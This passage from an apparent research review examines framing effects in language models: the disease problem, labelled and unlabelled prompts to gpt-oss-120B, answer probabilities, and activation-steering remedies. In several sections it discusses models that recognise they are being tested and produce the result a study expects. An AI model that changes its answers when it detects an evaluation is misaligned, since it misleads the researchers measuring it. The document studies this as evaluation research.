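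The explanations are more relevant to the disease problem. In the military scenarios, o3 worked out the average payoffs correctly about 85% of the time. In one run it found that all three options were equal and took the middle gamble, because a safe settlement would reward the other side's aggression. In another it found the same tie and negotiated, because that option carried the least risk. In Talboy and Fuller's test, GPT-4 also calculated that the programmes were equal and still changed its choice with the wording. A model that finds the options equal has to choose on some other basis, and the wording can provide one.

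Payne also removed the stories and gave o3 and GPT-4o the same choices in mathematical notation. When he allowed them to declare the options equal, they nearly always did. When he made them choose, both took the certain option in every valid answer, in the gain and loss versions alike. GPT-4o nevertheless had a 41-point gap on Chandramouli and Gernand's worded scenarios, so a model's answers in notation are evidently a poor guide to its answers about outbreaks and wildfires. The notation results are therefore weak evidence that o3 would choose the sure programme in both frames of the disease problem.

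Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, switched thinking on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and compared DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models with related conversational models. He used 30 management questions from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases, with answers on a rating scale. Overall, the reasoning models were slightly more biased, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

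On the five framing questions, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction from people, by about a third of the scale on average. More thinking did not reliably reduce the shift. GPT-5.1 was one of the seven, although it was one of the least sensitive to gains and losses in Ge and colleagues' experiment. The tasks are too different for the two results to contradict each other.

The reversal needs checking, because Malberg and colleagues found framing effects in the human direction with the same collection. Kraishan suggests that training newer models to give rational answers may have made them overcorrect, but he can't rule out that the reversal came from his choice of questions or other differences in method. Some of the questions reverse the answer scale between versions, and mishandling this could shift every model's score the same way. Nothing in the paper indicates such a mistake,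 but the five questions are few enough to check by hand.

The evidence that reasoning helps is better for questions where one option is plainly superior. *The Bias is in the Details* reports how often models avoided the biased answer to framing questions. In the paper's example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and another an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first is better. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, avoided the biased answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the conversational Qwen2.5-32B. OpenAI's o4-mini avoided it 94% of the time. The conversational GPT-4.1 reached 81%, so a model can score well without being trained to reason.

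*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly reports that models follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, more closely when they generate a thinking step first. They also show only weak loss aversion, but a framing effect can occur without loss aversion.

Anyone who runs the missing experiment will have to check that changing the thinking setting changes how much the model thinks. Kraishan limited the models' thinking to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (pieces of text), but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking version had no way to turn thinking off, so a researcher would have to compare them with related conversational models that were trained differently. The experiment should also include a version in which the sure option saves 250 people instead of 200. If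 thinking removed the gap between the two wordings in that version but not in the original, the model would be choosing the option that saves more people on average and following the wording only when the options are equal.

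## New scenarios and undisclosed experiments

Using a new story without naming the experiment can help show whether a model is responding to the wording or reproducing a published result. Bose tried this with gpt-oss-120B and found that the wording had almost no effect unless the prompt named the experiment. But the six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed gaps of 27 to 79 points between the two wordings, on the disease story and others, even though the prompts didn't mention framing. The effect therefore seems to depend on naming the experiment only for one model or one set of prompts.

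### Three explanations of a human-like result

A framing gap on the textbook problem has three main explanations:

- Sensitivity: the model responds to gain and loss wording in general, whatever the story is about.
- Recall: the model recognises the disease problem and reproduces the published result.
- Acting out: the model has learned what a framing study is supposed to show, and produces that result when it takes itself to be in one.

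To recall the answer, a model has to recognize the disease story or its numbers. A model that imitates participants in a framing study needs only a general rule, such as gambling when the options mention losses, which it can apply to a story it has never read.

Psychologists usually hide an experiment's purpose from participants because people who know it may change their behaviour to fit. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that models may also recognise a test and adapt their answers.

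The explanations make different predictions when the story is new and when the prompt doesn't name the experiment.

| Story and label | Sensitivity | Recall | Acting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook story, unnamed | Gap | Gap | Gap only if the model recognises the experiment |
| Invented story, unnamed | Gap | No gap | Gap only if the model recognises the experiment |
| Textbook story, named | Gap | Gap | Gap |
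| Invented story, named | Gap | No gap, or a smaller one | Gap |

Leaving the experiment unnamed can confound its results. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) examines this problem in market research, using GPT-4 to estimate how demand for a product changes with its price. In an experiment with people, random assignment keeps everything except the price the same on average. A model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and may do so differently for different prices. Similarly, in the disease problem, "400 people will die" could suggest a worse outbreak than "200 people will be saved" does, which would give a model a reason to choose differently. Telling it that the researcher picked the wording at random would remove that reason, but would also reveal the purpose of the experiment.

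### gpt-oss-120B with and without a label

Bose's framing experiment is part of PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. It tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Some prompts told the model which kind of study it was in, while others presented the same choice as a routine task, without psychological terms. The story was either the disease outbreak or an invented one about logistics failures. Some prompts also included a one-sentence persona describing the model's character. Each condition had 154 to 160 usable answers, and the published margins of error imply that this count applies to each frame separately.

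The table gives the framing gap in percentage points.

| Story and label | No persona | Agreeable persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook story, unnamed | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Invented story, unnamed | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Textbook story, named | 62 | 56 | −32 |
| Invented story, named | 79 | 54 | −46 |

Without a label or a persona, the model chose the sure option almost every time in both frames, whichever story it was given. The two gaps (0.020 and 0.019 in Bose's units) each amount to about three answers in 160, so both are ceiling results.

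Naming the experiment changed this. On the textbook story, the model still took the sure option 99.4% of the time in the gain frame, but only 37.5% of the time in the loss frame. Its preference reversed, and the 61.9-point gap was larger than the 50 points found in 1981. Without the name, the model already chose the sure option almost every time, so naming the experiment could create a gap only by making the model gamble when the prompt described losses.

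If the model had merely recalled the published percentages, the gap should have been largest on the disease outbreak, where those percentages come from. It was larger on the logistics failures, and Bose concludes that this rules out recall of the textbook figures. The model could still have been acting out a general rule about framing studies, which would apply to shipments as well as to patients. Bose suggests that a model might even follow such a rule more readily on new content, where no specific memory competes with it. On the disease problem, for example, the model has probably read that the two versions are equivalent.

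The difference between the stories is more than three standard errors, so chance variation between runs is an unlikely cause. But the wording could be responsible, because Bose used only one story of each kind, and Chandramouli and Gernand found that paraphrasing alone could move a model's gap by 50 points. The difference also disappeared with the agreeable persona. The case against recall still holds, because it requires only that a large gap persist on a story with no published result.

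Another part of Bose's study suggests what recall would look like. In Asch's conformity experiments, people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and about a third went along with the group. Bose told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was in a conformity experiment and gave it the agreeable persona. It followed the group on 46% of trials with lines, but on only 4% of trials that involved matching strings of invented symbols. In the same condition, gpt-oss-120B followed the group on 97% of line trials and 86% of symbol trials. Without the persona, it did so on 83% and 39%, so new content does not generally strengthen the effects of a label on this model.

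All the framing results come from one model, one provider and one temperature setting. Bose is an independent researcher working alone, and the paper is a preprint. Another group could easily repeat the experiment, since the code, prompts and answers are public. Testing several invented stories would make the result far more convincing than running the same one more times.

### What a wrong label would show

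The label might indicate which result the model should produce. Or it might indicate only that the model is a participant in an experiment, and the model then responds to the wording as it predicts a participant would. Bose's design can't distinguish these explanations, because the only label it used on the framing task was the correct one.

Bose proposes a test with wrong labels but has not yet run it. For example, the disease problem could be labeled a study of anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. If the model still showed a framing gap, then labeling the problem as an experiment would be enough to produce the gap, even with the wrong topic. If the gap disappeared, it would depend on the word "framing" in the label.

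A stricter version would also misstate the expected result. For example, the prompt could describe the framing effect as a tendency to gamble when the options are described as lives saved and to play safe when they are described as deaths. A model would then reverse its choices if it was following the description, but not if it was responding to the wording of the options. This test could fail if a model familiar with the real finding noticed the mistake and ignored it.

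One finding counts against the idea that gpt-oss-120B produces the expected result of any experiment named in its prompt. Bose also told the model that it was in a sunk-cost study, which tests whether people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The sunk-cost effect is well known, but the model did not show it. The largest difference in any condition was 2 points, and with no persona the difference was zero.

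The sunk-cost prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so a model acting out the expected result would have had to choose the option described as worse. In the disease problem, both options save the same number of lives on average, so the wording can change the model's choice without changing the expected number of lives saved. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the conformity experiment the model would state the correct length and then give the group's wrong answer.

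### A sceptical persona reverses the effect

The sceptical persona described the model as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". When the prompt also named the experiment, the gap fell from 62 to −32 points on the textbook story and from 79 to −46 on the invented one. The model chose the sure option more often when the outcomes were described as losses, the opposite of what people do. One sentence in the paper gives the −32 without its minus sign, but the results table includes it.

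Acting out explains this reversal better than sensitivity to the wording does. A model that has learned the expected result and is told to disagree can do the opposite, but a general response to loss wording doesn't explain why the direction would change. Bose accepts that the sentence may have worked as an instruction, so the reversal is poor evidence of how a sceptical character would choose.

A smaller reversal of 14 points appeared on the invented story with no label. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The persona may alter the response to the wording even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment, or the model may have recognised the experiment without the label.

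Other models respond differently to personas. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, wrote 15 prompts based on the disease problem and gave them to four models. Each model answered as a friendly pharmacist, as an economics professor with the same biography, and without a persona. Liu and colleagues expected the economist to be less affected by the wording, as some research on people suggests. Only GPT-4o-mini behaved as they expected. In DeepSeek-V3 the economist was more affected than the pharmacist, and in Mistral 7B the persona made little difference.

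Their task was not quite the disease problem, however. In the example they print, the model rates which of two programmes it prefers, one that will save 200 of 600 people or one that will result in 400 deaths. These are the same programme, and neither description involves a gamble. The test measures whether a model prefers the positive description when shown both. A model could recognise that the programmes are the same and still take more or less risk depending on which description it is given alone.

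### Models that need no label

Chandramouli and Gernand never mentioned framing to their six models, yet the gaps between the gain and loss frames were large. Recall of the disease story cannot explain most of these gaps. Without information cards, each model made 120 choices per frame, and 30 of them concerned the outbreak, so the outbreak can account for a drop of at most 30 sure choices from the gain frame to the loss frame. Llama 4 Maverick made 95 fewer sure choices in the loss frame, so at least 65 of that drop came from the 90 choices about money, equipment and forest.

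| Model | Gap, all four topics | Smallest possible gap without the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2 |

The models could still be acting out the framing effect, because all four stories keep the numbers from the 1981 study, with 600 units at risk and a sure option that saves a third of them. A model could recognise a framing experiment from those numbers alone. Jones and Steinhardt tested GPT-3 with different numbers but kept a deadly disease, and also found a gap between the two framings. A test that changed both the story and the numbers would be harder to recognise.

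In larger tests with newly written scenarios, Zhang et al. and Malberg et al. also found that wording affects models' answers, but neither group asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble.

A difference in prompts might help explain why gpt-oss-120B showed almost no gap without a label. Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts mentioned a decision-making study, which is a partial label, while Bose's unlabelled prompts presented a routine task.

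The temperature also differed, at 0.7 for Bose and 1 for Chandramouli and Gernand, but this is a poor explanation. If a model answers with a single letter, a temperature of 0.7 raises the odds of its choice to the power 1/0.7. Gemini's 97% and 70% would become about 99% and 77%. The gap would still be about 22 points, compared with 2 for gpt-oss-120B.

A strong preference for the sure option could hide a real effect. The loss wording divided Gemini's odds of a sure choice by about eight. If gpt-oss-120B had a 99.9% chance of taking the sure option in the gain frame, the same effect would lower that chance to 99.2% in the loss frame, a difference too small to detect with 160 answers. Other models have this preference too. Jev took the sure option in all 1,000 responses to Imperatrice and colleagues' edited scenario, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o almost always took it after reading information cards,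 except in the mirrored outbreak.

Bose's sceptical persona offers a partial check because, when the prompt had no label, it reduced sure choices to about half in both frames. At that level, an eightfold difference in odds between the frames would produce a gap of nearly 50 points. The gap on the textbook story was 4 points, plus or minus about 11. Either gpt-oss-120B is much less sensitive to the wording than Gemini, or the persona cancelled the effect, which is possible because it reversed the labelled results.

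The remaining explanation is a real difference between the models, which I think is the most likely one, though the evidence is thin. gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, while the other six answered directly. But the prompts changed along with the models, so the comparison can't show which caused the different results. Running gpt-oss-120B on Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts, and their six models on Bose's unlabelled ones, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

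### The same odds in different stories

Payne wrote his own scenarios so that they could not have been in the models' training data, and gave them all the same three options, one of them guaranteed. The table shows how often his five models, taken together, chose the guaranteed option. The models were o3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking.

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version | Difference |
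|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% | 30 |
| Border dispute in French | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | −6 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | −46 |

The odds never changed, but the difference ranged from 81 points to −46. Payne takes this as proof that the models were not following a memorised rule to gamble when facing losses, since they would have applied it to careers as well as to championships. This is a fair argument against the crudest form of acting out, but weaker evidence for sensitivity to wording, because the two versions of the career scenario also differ in their facts, as they do in the championship game. In the loss version, the person's industry is shrinking and companies are laying people off, so it is prudent to take the guaranteed job. In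 the gain version, new fields are growing.

The wording of the outcomes, meanwhile, hardly changes. In the disease problem, the loss frame describes outcomes as deaths. Payne's loss versions offer a chance of "preventing" further decline or "securing" territory, so they describe the options by what they achieve, as "saved" does. His experiment tests whether a model takes more risks in a bad situation, as prospect theory predicts, but not whether it treats two descriptions of the same result differently.

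The stories also outweighed the stated payoffs. In a scenario where its team was 15 points behind, GPT-4o defended the riskiest tactic as the only realistic chance of a comeback, although success would have been worth only two points.

The border dispute comes closer to changing only the wording. In both versions, a rival state has occupied land that the model's state claims. The loss version adds that the land rightfully belongs to the model's state, while the gain version presents the crisis as an opportunity to expand that state's control. The guaranteed option, a negotiated settlement, was 42 points less popular in the loss version. Still, a leader might reasonably risk more to recover territory than to acquire it.

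Translating that scenario into French cut the difference from 42 points to 15, and the effect shrank in all five models. Almost all of the change came from the gain version, where negotiation fell from 68% to 40%. Payne suggests that the French terms, or the French text in the training data, make escalation seem more acceptable. That should have affected the loss version as well, but negotiation stayed at 25% there. A simpler possibility is that the French gain version has slightly different connotations, since paraphrasing can change the difference even within one language.

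Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios, because the differences disappeared when the options were written in mathematical notation. In that format, GPT-4o and o3 called the options equal in 396 of 400 answers when they were allowed to, and always chose the certain option when they had to pick one.

The notation removed more than the language, though. In the working that Payne reproduces, o3 starts from the rule V(Δ) = Δ, which makes an outcome's value equal to its size. If that rule was part of the problem, as it appears to have been, calling the options equal was the correct answer and reveals nothing about the model's preferences. One example has a reference point of −3, but its payoffs are still +0.5, +1 and +2, so the model never had to compare losses. In another answer o3 referred to a "prospect-theory" value function and still declared the options equal,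 which shows that a model can mention the theory without following its predictions. The forced choices are harder to explain by the rule, since it gave no reason to prefer certainty. But they are a ceiling result, like gpt-oss-120B's unlabelled answers, so they could still hide an effect of the gain and loss versions.

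## Answer probabilities and internal activations

A model can choose the same option in both frames but give it a much lower probability in one, for example 90% in the gain frame and 56% in the loss frame. A researcher who records only the more likely answer then finds no framing gap.

This matters when software acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model gives that option a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes it to a person. With the numbers above, such a system would act automatically under the gain wording but pass the decision to a person under the loss wording.

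### Jev on the disease problem

Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns choices and probabilities but no text, is designed for this kind of software. Between 30 September and 5 October 2026, Imperatrice and colleagues gave it the disease problem and an edited version, using both frames and both orders of the options. They collected 250 responses per combination, or 2,000 in all.

| Version and frame | Sure choices out of 500 | Approximate probability of the sure option |
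|---|---|---|
| Original, gain | 500 | 95% |
| Original, loss | 485 | 58% to 63% |
| Edited, gain | 500 | 66% to 72% |
| Edited, loss | 500 | 79% to 80% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's confidence scores. With two options, Jev's confidence is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely option, so a confidence of 90% means a probability of 95%. The ranges cover the two orders.

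On the original problem, Jev's choices show a framing gap of 3 points, compared with 50 for the students in 1981. Jev chose the risky option 15 times, always when it was listed first. The frame had a much larger effect on Jev's answer probabilities. The loss frame raised the probability of the risky option by 32.49 points when the sure option came first and by 36.14 when it came second, an average of 34.31. If Jev drew its answers at random from these probabilities, its framing gap would be near the top of the usual human range of 20 to 35 points.

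On the edited version, the loss frame lowered the risky option's probability by 14.22 points in one order and 7.11 in the other, an average of 10.67. This is the reverse of the usual framing effect, and it was not visible in the 1,000 choices.

The published margins of error are only about half a point either way, but they reflect variation across repeats of the same prompt, not across different stories.

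### Why the direction changed

Contamination is one possible reason for the change of direction. If Jev learned the human result along with the famous text, it might lean towards the gamble when that text mentions deaths. Jev gave the sure option about 60% in the loss frame, where the textbook figure is 22%, so it wasn't simply repeating the published percentages, but it could have learned the direction of the human result.

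Contamination alone can't explain the reversal. A model that responded to the frame only when it recognised the problem would show no shift on a new story, but Jev shifted the other way. Something in the edited scenario must have made the sure option more attractive in the loss frame. Imperatrice and colleagues describe that scenario only as a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one with the same expected value. The paper doesn't print the text, so readers would have to check the public data and code to see what else changed.

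A difference between the scenarios could explain both results without any recall. The same paper has good evidence that Jev's answers depend heavily on the scenario. In the conjunction task, a model has to say whether a person is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone can't be less likely. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the original scenario and wrong in all 500 to an edited version, which looks like a memorised answer. But two unfamiliar scenarios can also give opposite results: when the researchers wrote 30 more, Jev was right every time on eleven, wrong every time on nine and inconsistent on the rest.

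They wrote no such set for framing, so the edited scenario may not be typical. Editing a problem doesn't always reverse Jev's response. In the sunk-cost task, money already spent raised the probability of investing more by 5 to 9 points in both the original and edited versions, although Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses.

The change of sign therefore suggests that a difference between the two scenarios affected the result, perhaps along with some recall of the original. It is weak evidence that recall alone was responsible.

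### How far Jev resembles a chat model

Jev's probabilities may mean something different from a chat model's, so its 34 points are not an estimate for chat models. TypeSafe trained Jev's probabilities to be calibrated against outcomes, which means that about 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% should turn out to be correct. The disease problem has no correct answer, so it is unclear what a probability of 60% for the sure option measures. When a chat model replies with a single letter, the probability of that letter is the share of runs that would produce it at temperature 1.

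Researchers can still make the same comparison in a chat model if they have access to its probabilities, as Binz and Schulz did with GPT-3. Reasoning models are harder to measure this way because once such a model has written that it will take the sure option, it is almost certain to give the matching letter, whatever the frame. Any effect of the wording is then in the reasoning, so a researcher has to run the problem many times to detect it.

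Recording only the most likely answer hides far more of a shift in answer probabilities than sampling does. Bose sampled gpt-oss-120B's answers, so the model's ceiling results could hide a small shift, but not one as large as Jev's.

### Slanted descriptions in three small models

Answer probabilities show that a frame has changed a model's preference, but not where in the model the change happens. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the location in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used about 24,000 decisions, such as which patient to treat first or how to rule in a US Supreme Court case. The framings emphasise a particular value, stress immediate or long-term consequences, or describe an option more vividly. They do not contrast gains with losses, and none of the decisions offers the disease problem's choice between a sure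 option and a gamble.

Some of these framings add reasons as well as changing the description. In one of the paper's examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which is an argument for leaving the post up. The researchers also slanted each item towards the option the model had not chosen. Their results therefore show how often a slanted description overturns a choice, which is a looser test than one of description invariance.

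Emphasising a value changed 36% to 47% of choices, depending on the model, while plain paraphrases changed 18% to 22%. Vivid language changed 9% to 17%, no more than paraphrases did. Few tests of the disease problem include a comparison with plain paraphrases.

Hwang and colleagues also counted the items where the choice stayed the same but the probabilities moved by at least 15 percentage points. (Their threshold is 0.3 because it adds the changes in both options.) These made up 17% of items for Qwen, 13% for Mistral and 4% for Llama, although the paper's tables give inconsistent counts of Llama's large shifts. Most of Jev's responses to the original disease problem would fall in this group.

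The researchers used the logit lens to look inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the model into scores for the next word, which the model normally does only at the end. In all three models, the items where the choice changed separated from the rest mainly in the middle and final layers, and the researchers conclude that framing acts late. Some separation by the last layer is inevitable, because a changed answer requires changed scores there. There might also be an earlier difference that the lens can't convert into words.

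The words the lens picked out are open to a similar doubt. When the framing concerned time, the words for Mistral included "immediate" and "instantly". These may be a sign that urgency affected the decision, or they may only reflect what the reworded options were about.

### Removing the directions that framing moves

The same paper proposes a remedy called VALIGN, which changes both the prompt and the activations. The researchers prompt the model to step back from urgency and vividness and let its core values guide it. They then add a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations. They extract this vector by asking the model what values it uses to make decisions. Finally, they remove from the activations the four directions along which the time and vividness framings had moved them most.

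The table shows the percentage of choices that changed, averaged over the three kinds of framing.

| Model | No intervention | Instruction to judge objectively | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9 | 52.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 | 53.1 | 21.1 |

Hwang and colleagues take the middle column to mean that simple instructions make the framing effect worse. But with two options, a model that answered at random would change its choice about half the time, and all three figures are close to that. The instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general, or how the researchers extracted them, without making the models more sensitive to framing.

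VALIGN reduced the changes by 17% to 54% of the original rate. Removing the framing directions was essential in Llama. Without that step, time framings changed 46% of its choices, compared with 30% with no intervention.

The method would need new directions for the disease problem, taken from pairs of gain and loss wordings. Removing whatever separates "saved" from "die" might also weaken a model's ability to distinguish winning 3,500 from losing 3,500, which it needs for gambles like those Ge and colleagues used. A fair test would therefore include both the disease problem and such gambles.

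### A reduction that random directions match

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to reduce many biases at once in two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They mention the disease problem only as an illustration. They test framing with the management questions from Malberg and colleagues, which are answered on a rating scale. Framing is one of 30 biases in a group they call judgment. Another group covers how information is presented, but it tests only whether the order of two chatbot answers affects which one a model prefers.

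They first tried instructing the models to think carefully and rely on objective facts, adding GPT-4o-mini to the other two models. On the framing questions, the models gave matching answers to the two versions 17.7% of the time without the instruction and 24.3% with it. With 100 pairs of questions per model, the improvement is only about twice its standard error. The measure also ignores the direction of a change, which matters because Kraishan found reversed shifts on questions from the same collection.

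They then changed the activations directly, by a method called steering:

new activations = old activations − α × direction

The direction is the average difference between a model's activations when the prompt encourages a mental shortcut and when it warns against one. The number α sets how strongly the direction is applied. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%, and by 27.9% on average in the judgment group. That group had 100 test questions covering 30 biases, so only about three concerned framing if the researchers sampled evenly.

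A comparison with random directions weakens the result further. At a strength of 1.5, the judgment direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111. In Qwen, the judgment direction lowered the score by 0.120 and random directions by 0.123. None of the paper's eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Huang and colleagues argue that their directions still have a small and consistent advantage, but random directions did better in three of the eight. The drop in bias seems to depend more on disturbing the model at all than on the direction used.

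Disturbing a model can also damage it. In a preliminary test with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. A model in that state may give fewer biased answers simply because fewer of its answers are usable. The paper later reports that Llama kept its abilities almost intact, but at a strength of only 0.1, which lowered its bias scores by just 0.05 to 0.09. The large reductions in bias needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. With judgment steering at a strength of 2.2 in the later test, Qwen's average accuracy on 25 other benchmarks dropped by 19 points.

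Huang and colleagues also claim that biases have identifiable representations inside the models. As evidence, they report that a simple classifier can use the activations to distinguish prompts that encourage a shortcut from prompts that warn against it. They rejected their first version of this test because the classifier succeeded even in the earliest layers, which suggested that it was detecting an added instruction. In the improved version, both prompts contain an instruction, with different wording. For judgment biases, the classifier still averaged 99.8% over the 80 layers, so its accuracy can't have been below about 86% in any layer, including the earliest. By the researchers' own standard, it may again be detecting the words of the instruction.

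### Instruction tuning and the pull of certainty

Huang and colleagues also report that earlier work found human-like framing effects in language models, sometimes stronger after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They cite two papers for this. One is Echterhoff and colleagues' test, which concerned student admissions. The other, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), studied the certainty effect and two biases less closely related to the disease problem, but did not test gain and loss framing. Imperatrice and colleagues cite *Instructed to Bias* correctly, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) lists the certainty effect and the framing effect as separate biases.

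The certainty effect is a preference for a guaranteed result over a gamble that is worth more on average. Itzhak and colleagues illustrate it with two choices:

- a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000
- an 80% chance of $4,000 or $3,000 for certain.

The $4,000 option has the higher average payoff in both choices. People tend to take it in the first choice but switch to the certain $3,000 in the second. The odds differ between the two choices and both involve only gains, so people are not switching because the same outcomes were described differently.

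The effect, measured as the increase in the share of choices going to the $3,000 option when it becomes certain, was stronger in tuned models. It was zero for the original GPT-3 and 0.67 for text-davinci-003, a version trained with instructions and human feedback. With tuning, it rose from 0.03 to 0.29 for Mistral and from 0.09 to 0.17 for Google's T5. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the researchers took the original models' answers from the likelihood of each option and the tuned models' answers from the text those models generated.

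If tuning does strengthen models' preference for guaranteed outcomes, it could help explain why some models choose the sure option in both frames of the disease problem.
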